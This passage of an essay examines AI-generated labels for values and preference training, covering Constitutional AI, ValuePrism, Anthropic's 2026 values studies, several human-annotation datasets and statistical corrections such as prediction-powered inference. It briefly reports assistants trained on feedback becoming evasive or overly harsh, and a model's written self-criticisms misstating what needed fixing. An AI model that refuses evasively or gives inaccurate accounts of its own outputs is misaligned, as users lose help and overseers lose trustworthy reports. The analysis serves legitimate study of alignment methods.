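GPT-4's average is close to the students' only because the differences on individual test sets cancel out. On UltraChat, GPT-4 was 15 percentage points more favourable than the students, and a second company's model was even more favourable. On Evol-Instruct, both models were less favourable than the students, so GPT-4 does not always rate a model trained on its labels more highly than people do. Each test set contributed fewer than 100 comparisons, so the individual figures are rough.

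Developers also add more model labels on top of these. *Text2Grad* (2025) includes a prompt for generating new annotations of UltraFeedback answers. The annotations mark the phrases that best show an answer's strengths and weaknesses.

### Values listed by GPT-4

Sorensen's team wanted a model that could represent several conflicting values at once. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", their dataset's format pairs honesty, which counts against the lie, with the friend's well-being, which counts in favor of it. The situations came from users of the demo of Delphi, a model trained largely on Social Chemistry. They are an odd sample of moral life, and the largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger.

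In the first check, all three Mechanical Turk workers rated 91% of the items as good. When asked to write in any missing values, rights or duties, they did so 0.35% of the time. In the second check, people from a wider range of backgrounds agreed with 81% of the items and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

The gap between 0.35% and 30% probably comes mostly from how the question was asked. Writing out a missing duty takes effort, so paid workers have a reason to skip it. In the second check, people could just report that something was missing, and many wrote only "Yes". The true rate of omissions is hard to estimate from either figure, but 0.35% is poor evidence that GPT-4's lists were complete.

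Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. However, the sample included only 34 Hispanic people, compared with 168 white people. If individual rates of agreement had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study could easily have missed a five-point gap between those two groups. They also found that groups differed much more on a few items, for example by political orientation.

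A check limited to the United States cannot reveal a duty that GPT-4 omits and American readers also overlook. In Chen's situation, GPT-4 might list care and personal freedom but not obedience to a father, and American readers might not notice the omission. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and hoped to extend the study to other countries.

An omission of this kind would carry over to Kaleido, the model trained on the dataset. Kaleido was taught which values are relevant to a situation using the values GPT-4 listed for it as positive examples and values from other situations as negative examples. If GPT-4 never listed obedience for situations like Chen's, obedience could appear there only as a negative example.

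People slightly preferred the lists from the larger versions of Kaleido to GPT-4's. But Kaleido's relevance scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who called a value relevant. The team released ValuePrism for research only, so it is less likely than the other two methods to have influenced commercial chatbots.

### What Anthropic discloses now

Anthropic still publishes the principles it wants its models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts two ways of guiding a model, clear rules and cultivated judgement. Anthropic mainly pursues the second, and wants Claude to have "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". This may well produce a better assistant than 16 short principles would, but it makes a single label harder to check. An outsider can assess whether one answer is less harmful than another under a one-sentence principle,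 but would find it much harder to tell whether a label reflects good judgement.

*Claude’s values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, measures the values that three Claude models express. It attributes the differences between the models to "character training" and many other fine-tuning decisions. It does not report how many of the labels used in that training came from people and how many from models, so nobody outside Anthropic could fill in the first table in this section for Claude Opus 4.7.

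### Measuring a model's values with another model

*Values in the Wild* (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that were mostly factual, which left 308,210. Claude then named the values the assistant expressed in each conversation, using one to four words per value. This produced a list of 3,307 values, and human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

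For the 2026 study, staff grouped the list by hand into 339 broader values. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. Claude marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The team then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four axes, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution. These axes account for 15% of the variation between conversations, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

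Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of the plan's quality.

The differences between models are small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If conversations are roughly normally distributed along the axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

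The controls depend on the same labeller, because Claude also identified the task, the topic and the user's values. The prompt in the 2025 version limited user values to those stated explicitly. If the 2026 prompt had the same rule, a Hindi speaker's courteous tone would not count as a value, and some of the warmth attributed to the language could be Claude matching the user's courtesy.

### A blind spot in training and measurement

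The tuned Llama model often labelled Chinese texts about filial piety "care" where annotators chose "authority". If Claude did the same with advice while serving as a feedback model, it might not score a response any higher for telling a man to ask his father's permission, and training would make that advice rarer. If Claude were also used to measure the values in responses, its labels would barely show the decline, because it would rarely have recorded respect for parental authority even before training.

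If t is the true share of conversations that express a value, the measured share is:

measured share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here s is the chance that the labeller detects the value when it is present, and f is the chance that it reports the value when it is absent. Suppose training cuts t from 20% to 5%, and f is 2%.

| Labeller recognizes the value | Measured before training | Measured after training | Measured fall |
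|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 17.6% | 5.9% | 11.7 points |
| 10% of the time | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.2 points |

The measured fall is the real fall of 15 points multiplied by s − f. If s equals f, the measured share stays the same however much the model changes, and a larger sample would not help.

No study has shown that this has happened to Claude, but the conditions for it exist. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Models from different companies share many errors, and a model labelling its own replies probably has even more errors in common with the model it is judging. The list of values also came from Claude's labels, so a value that Claude never named in 2025 could not appear in 2026 unless staff added it. Anthropic has used the same list to write dilemmas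 for testing twelve leading models from several companies, so any gaps in the list would carry over to those tests.

The filter can also remove conversations that involve values. The 2025 prompt lists calculating the compound interest on $1,000 as an example of a purely objective request, so the study would have excluded that conversation, even though someone who believes that lending at interest is wrong might consider it a moral matter.

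Anthropic reports three checks. Each would catch some errors, but none is well suited to finding a value that the labeller generally misses:

- **Manual review** can show that the labels Claude gave are right. If reviewers mainly looked at values Claude had already named, the 98.8% in the 2025 study reveals little about those it missed.
- **Translation** of 800 conversations into eight languages can show that the labeller finds warmth more readily in Hindi than in English. If it overlooks a value in every language, its labels will agree perfectly.
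- **Comparison with impressions** showed that the results fit how staff and users describe the models. For example, users had noticed that Opus 4.7 hedges more. As The Decoder points out, the results largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so this is not an independent check.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not rule out remaining bias between languages. A stronger test would have speakers of Hindi, Arabic and other languages label a sample of replies without seeing Claude's labels. Outsiders would struggle to run this test, partly for good privacy reasons. In a pilot, Anthropic gave external researchers only aggregated results, not the conversations, although they were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company.

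### Which effects on trained models are established

Training on a model's labels changes behaviour in both intended and unintended ways. When Bai's team trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, although the team judged this by impression. Human labels have similar effects, such as making assistants evasive.

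A labeller's skew towards particular groups may carry over to the trained model, but this is only an inference. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to a Claude Sonnet model, both directly and as requests for advice, and compared the answers with survey data from 90 countries. Pourdavood argues that a constitution may build its authors' culture into a model. That may be true, but comparing a finished model with a survey cannot separate the constitution's influence from that of the original training text or human preference labels.

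A developer could separate them by training copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, labeled by a model for one copy, by Indian annotators for another and by German annotators for a third. People in both countries would then judge the results. None of the three projects did anything like this.

The size of any such effect is also hard to estimate. Preference tuning can turn a labeller's slight lean into a strong one, while human labels and the rest of the training data may dilute it. The July 2026 study doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know which properties of its training data cause the differences between languages, but suggests the amount and type of text available in each may be responsible.

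### What developers gain

GPT-4 produced all of ValuePrism for $1,043.80, about half a cent per item. If people had spent a minute on each item at $15 an hour, the low end of what the team paid its checkers, it would have cost about $55,000. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that propose replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen mention speed, eight mention cost, eight mention more diverse data and six mention protecting people from harm.

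Relabelling is also much easier with AI feedback. After Bai's team decided that evasive answers were a fault, its existing human labels still rated them highly, and correcting that would have meant hiring people again. With a model, a developer can edit the principle and rerun the labelling. A model also applies one written standard to every text, which makes its labels more consistent, including the wrong ones.

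AI feedback reduces the amount of harmful text workers read but does not eliminate it. In Constitutional AI, a model wrote 77% of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but crowdworkers wrote the other 42,496 by trying to get such answers from a model. Agnew and colleagues, who are generally critical of replacing people with models, accept that the models' technical weaknesses do not undermine the case for protecting people.

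### What the labels can lose

A 20% score from a feedback model does not identify any dissenting readers, so minority readings are hard to recover from it. Models can also give a narrower range of answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected 100 responses per question and identity, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible positions.

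That study found less of a problem with annotation than its title suggests. Its annotation tasks covered toxicity and the positive rewording of text. Naming an identity changed the models' answers very little on these tasks, so the models did not misrepresent groups. Wang and colleagues therefore accept model labels in some cases, such as datasets that would be too expensive to label by hand.

When models replace human annotators, researchers also lose the reasons behind a label, even though models readily write explanations. Bai's team found that their largest model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. The written criticisms were evidently not a reliable account of what needed fixing. People sometimes give poor reasons too, but a researcher can question an annotator and may learn that the codebook is at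 fault.

Agnew's team argues that researchers understand a person's rating partly by imagining themselves in that person's place. They give the example of an alien that enters a laboratory and presses "2" on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has a number but no reason to think it expresses a preference. The analogy is somewhat weak for language models, because they learned from human writing, but it is stronger when the researcher knows little about the culture concerned. For example, an annotator in Dhaka can explain that "cave warrior" is an insult, but a researcher abroad may not notice that the model missed it.

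Human annotators also keep up with changing attitudes. Agnew and colleagues note that a model trained on text from before 2018 could not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted in March 2018. Developers now release new models often, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### A say in the rules

Agnew and colleagues' most serious objection to replacing people with models would apply even if models labelled perfectly. People who take part in developing a system can withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist, and they can report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist. A model does none of this for them, so replacing people gives the developer more control. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson likewise distinguish whether a model can replace people from whether it should, and expect the second question to remain however much the technology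 improves.

One could reply that paid annotators never had much say. The crowdworkers in Constitutional AI chose between answers under instructions that Anthropic wrote and later changed, and researchers picked the principles. Agnew's team largely agrees, describing much participation as shallow and distinguishing involvement in a process from power over it.

The reply is a strong argument against treating crowd work as democratic, but it doesn't rule out a loss. Annotators who reject a company's idea of harm can at least record their disagreement in the data, where a later researcher may find it. Agnew and colleagues add that some people may be glad to give up the work, and that developers should ask them.

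Written principles could give people more influence than labelling did, because the public can debate 16 sentences but not 182,831 labels. Bai's team called its own principles ad hoc and said a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them and adapt them to where a model is used. *Values in the Wild* cites a 2024 project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that used public input to align a model.

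A principle leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it. People in Lagos, Lima and Stockholm could all approve of choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and still disagree about whether that person would help write a post about God's law. If only a model applies the principle, their agreement on its wording gives them no say in how it is interpreted.

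## Human labels kept person by person, and model labels corrected by them

A project with only a few hundred human labels can use them to check whether a model labels texts as well as another member of a group would, and to correct a total calculated from the model's labels. Both uses depend on storing each person's answer with some information about that person.

The same human labels can't repair a training set, because they don't show which of the model's other labels are wrong. They also have weaknesses, and workers secretly using a model to answer for them may become the most serious one.

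### Three datasets that store every answer

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people judge whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people which replies they preferred. None of the three teams asked people to label moral foundations.

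| | DICES | PRISM | Community Alignment (Zhang and Milli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 in the US and India, 123 more in the US | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Question | Is the chatbot's last reply unsafe? | How good is each of up to four replies? | Which of four replies is best? |
| Size | 1,340 conversations | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
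| People per text | 60 to 123 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The DICES conversations come from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot. Aroyo's team recruited Americans of different ages and races, who each rated the same 350 conversations. Each person answered 16 questions per conversation about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that person's rating "unsafe". The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The same number of ratings would have covered about 12,000 conversations at three ratings each.

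In-house safety experts were much stricter than these raters. In 30% of the conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the raters' majority label was "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there afterwards. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The team suggests that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject. But 61 of all 104 raters called it unsafe, which implies that about 64% of those who were neither Black nor White did so, and it is therefore the White raters who stand out. The groups are also so small that the 95% interval for the gap between Black and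 White raters runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the team picked this conversation as an illustration.

Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found that race and gender have combined effects, especially among South Asian and East Asian women. They also report that Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to severe harm, and that education affected this group differently. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so I would treat the findings about them as tentative.

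Kirk's team recruited English speakers through Prolific, with samples roughly matched to the US and UK censuses. Participants talked to several of 21 models about anything they liked, about their values, and about something controversial where they lived. They rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what counted as good. The models' ranking changed with the raters' region. One Llama model fell seven places among people in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people could not clearly separate the ten best models.

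Kirk and colleagues also simulated a panel choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better on average but left non-white people worse off.

PRISM is rarely useful for comparing how two groups react to the same text, because the person who wrote each prompt was the only one who rated it. Community Alignment is better for this comparison, and its annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

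### Replies that nobody could choose

Storing every answer doesn't capture a view that the options leave out. Zhang and Milli's team surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot. For most requests, the choices included a balanced reply and either a traditional and a secular reply or one stressing security and one stressing self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and by the team's calculation they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

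The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person's score on one dimension comes from about seven requests, if the team divided them evenly across dimensions. Someone who chose at random among the three written replies would score 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of the scatter around "balanced" must be noise.

The finding about missing options does not depend on that scatter. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the prompt asked for four replies with diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60%. Both figures are approximate because GPT-4o classified the replies, and its accuracy was 80% to 91% on those the team had labelled. A devout annotator who sees four secular replies will still pick one, and the dataset will record that choice as a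 preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted for diverse values when generating most of the opening replies in Community Alignment.

### Predicting one annotator at a time

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can learn to predict each annotator's labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* did this for the 23 annotators of its moral foundations tweets. For each foundation, a small language model, BERT, turned the tweet into a list of numbers, and a further layer predicted whether a particular annotator would see the foundation's virtue, its vice or neither in the tweet.

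The simpler version of this layer adds three numbers per annotator to the scores for the three labels:

annotator's scores = tweet's scores + annotator's leanings

Suppose a tweet's purity scores give probabilities of 14% for virtue, 23% for vice and 63% for neither. If an annotator's leanings toward these labels are 0, +1.2 and −0.3 respectively, that person's probabilities become 10%, 56% and 34%, and the predicted label changes to vice. The larger version gives each annotator a separate set of weights, so two people can differ in how they react to particular features of a tweet.

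The table shows F1 scores for predicting individual labels, averaged over virtue, vice and neither.

| Foundation | No annotator information | Three numbers each | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Authority and purity improved most, so much of what looked like noise in these labels was a stable habit of the person labelling. In the simpler version, that habit may be only a threshold for applying a label, because replacing the learned numbers with how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. The larger version must have learned something more, but some of that could be the topics each person had worked on, since some groups of annotators never labelled a tweet in common.

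The method works only for annotators whose labels the model has already learned from. The team tested it on new tweets but not on new people, and the 23 annotators had each supplied about 5,600 labels on average. A project can't use this model to predict how Muslim readers would label a text unless the model's annotators already include Muslims and the project knows who they are. The team had no access to demographic records. Orlikowski's results with annotator IDs also suggest that little of what the model learns about these annotators would carry over to new ones.

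When the team averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the version with separate weights also matched the combined human labels less closely than a model trained directly on those labels. That version had to predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen.

### The alternative annotator test

A project may only want to know whether a model can take over from its annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a procedure for deciding this:

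1. At least three people label the same texts. Between 50 and 100 randomly chosen texts are usually enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each text, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
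4. The model beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

In tests of six models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of them. The results depended heavily on the allowance, ε, with nearly every model passing when it was above 0.3 and nearly every model failing when it was below 0.05. Results also varied within a single dataset, in which experts judged emotional support for queer teenagers. Every model labelled sensitivity well, but all of them failed on four of the ten qualities.

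For value-laden text, the main problem is that the test rewards giving the majority label. The paper proves that when annotators choose between fixed labels, the ideal model always does this. Given 100 comments like the one about God's law, it would label all of them offensive, as the seven readers do, and never give the label chosen by the three religious conservatives.

| Person set aside | Model agrees with | Person agrees with | Result |
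|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 6 of the other 9 | 6 of the other 9 | tie, so the allowance decides for the model |
| One of the three | 7 of the other 9 | 2 of the other 9 | model wins on every comment |
| One of the three, tested only against the other two | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | model loses on every comment |

The model outperforms all ten people and passes with a perfect score, although it disagrees with three of them every time. It outperforms the conservatives most clearly, because the test counts anyone who disagrees with the majority as a weak annotator.

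The paper suggests giving minority annotators more weight in subjective tasks. In this example, each conservative would need more than three and a half times the weight of each other reader before the model failed, and any particular weight would be hard to justify. Running the test within each group, as Omar and Dror's team recommends for its related test, avoids choosing a weight but requires more annotators. Three people from each of Davani's eight regions would make 24 annotators, and at 100 texts each they would have to supply 2,400 labels instead of 300. The adjustment for multiple comparisons also becomes stricter, so each group may need more texts.

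A failure within a group doesn't prove skew either. If the members disagree with each other a lot, there is little consensus to compare the model with, and even a good model will often fail the test.

### Correcting a total with 400 human labels

Sometimes the goal is a single figure, such as the share of posts on a platform that a group would say break its rules. A model can label every post, but its estimate will be too low if it is more lenient than the group. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct such an estimate with a small random sample of human labels.

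Suppose a model marks 20% of 10,000 texts as violations. Members of the group label 400 of these texts, chosen at random, and mark 30%. On the same 400, the model marks 21%. The model's figure is therefore 9 points too low on the sample, and the method adds those 9 points to its total:

corrected share = 20% + (30% − 21%) = 29%

The result is slightly below the group's own 30% because the model marked a larger share of texts in the sample than in the whole collection, which suggests that violations are slightly more common in the sample.

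The standard error depends on how often the model and the people disagree:

standard error = √(D/n + M/N)

D is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the person's (each counted as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), M is the variance of the model's labels, n is 400 and N is 10,000. The percentages alone don't determine D. Assume that the model and the people both marked 72 of the 400 texts. The people then marked 48 that the model missed, and the model marked 12 that the people did not, so they disagreed on 15% of the texts. This gives:

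D = 0.15 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142

M = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

standard error = √(0.142/400 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.019

The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 33%. With the human labels alone, the estimate would be 30% with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.9. Adding the model's labels improves precision about as much as 170 extra human labels would, a useful but modest gain. If the project had used the model's labels without correction, it would have reported a wrong estimate of 20%, with a narrow interval from 19% to 21%.

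The benefit shrinks quickly as disagreement grows:

| Texts marked by both | Disagreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 84 (every text the model marked) | 9% | 1.5 points |
| 72 | 15% | 1.9 points |
| 60 | 21% | 2.3 points |
| 25 (about what chance would give) | 38.5% | 3.1 points |

In the last row, the project would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's labels. The weight is chosen from the data and falls towards zero when the labels are uninformative. With 72 shared marks, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 29.3% with a standard error of 1.8 points.

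*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many human labels to collect. With an assumed 72 shared marks, the unweighted method would need about 680 human labels to reach a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with about 930 without a model.

All these figures depend on the 400 texts being a random sample of the collection. If the project had picked them because they looked contentious, the 9-point correction would not apply to the rest. Angelopoulos's team extends the method to some cases where the sample differs from the collection, but the project then needs to know how the two differ.

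The standard errors also assume that a different member of the group labels each text. Suppose five people label 80 texts each, and the share of texts marked varies between members with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two of Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan annotators were 22 points apart, so that isn't an extreme assumption. The standard error rises from 1.9 to nearly 5 points. With 40 people labelling ten texts each, it would be about 2.4. For a claim about a group, recruiting more people often helps more than collecting more labels from the same people.

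### Why the correction does not repair a training set

The corrected figure of 29% applies to the collection as a whole. If the sample is typical, about 1,440 of the model's labels on the other 9,600 texts contradict the labels the group would give, and the method doesn't identify which ones. A classifier trained on the file would still learn the model's leniency.

Changing random "no" labels to "yes" until the total reached 29% would make the labels less accurate. In the sample, the people marked only 48 of the 316 texts that the model had left unmarked, so about 85% of such changes would introduce a new error.

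Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the method to medians and regression coefficients. A researcher could use it to estimate whether the group is more likely to consider posts that mention religion to be violations. This estimate also describes the collection as a whole, not any individual post.

The 48 misses are still worth reading. If most of them are insults phrased as exaggerated praise, the project team can rewrite the codebook, rerun the model and have people label a new sample. If they have nothing obvious in common, the only safe fix is to have people relabel the texts that matter most.

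### Where the human labels fall short

Comparisons between groups depend on how the groups are defined, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse. Raters of the 350 conversations are divided into five racial groups, three age groups and two genders, and for the other 990, India is a single category. The published categories don't include religion, which would probably matter more than age for the comment about God's law. PRISM records religion in participants' own words, but its participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

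Finer categories have fewer people in each, which makes a group's averages less reliable. Quality checks can shrink the groups further. Homan's team looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, repeated the same answer, or worked suspiciously fast or slowly, then inspected their answers by hand. Frequent disagreement can be a sign of carelessness, but it can also be sincere. Among the raters of the 350 conversations, the removals don't seem to have targeted one race. The team dropped six of 29 Black raters and five of 30 White raters, though none of the 22 Latino raters.

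Crowd workers may also ask a model for the answer. Kirk's team discouraged participants from submitting model-written text in late 2023, when 84% of them had already used a language model in some form. Wu and Piper replaced 12% of their human story morals, but that figure is only a rough guide to how common the practice is. Labels are harder to check than sentences because they have no writing style to examine. Attention checks won't help much, since a model passes them easily.

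This contamination is worse than ordinary carelessness because it hides the skew that the human labels are meant to reveal. Suppose a quarter of the 400 labels in the example came from workers who copied a model as lenient as the one under test. The remaining workers must then have marked 33% of their texts for the total to reach 30% (0.75 × 33% + 0.25 × 21%). The right correction would have been 12 points, giving 32% instead of 29%. The copied labels would also reduce the measured disagreement, which would make the standard error smaller even though the estimate was worse.
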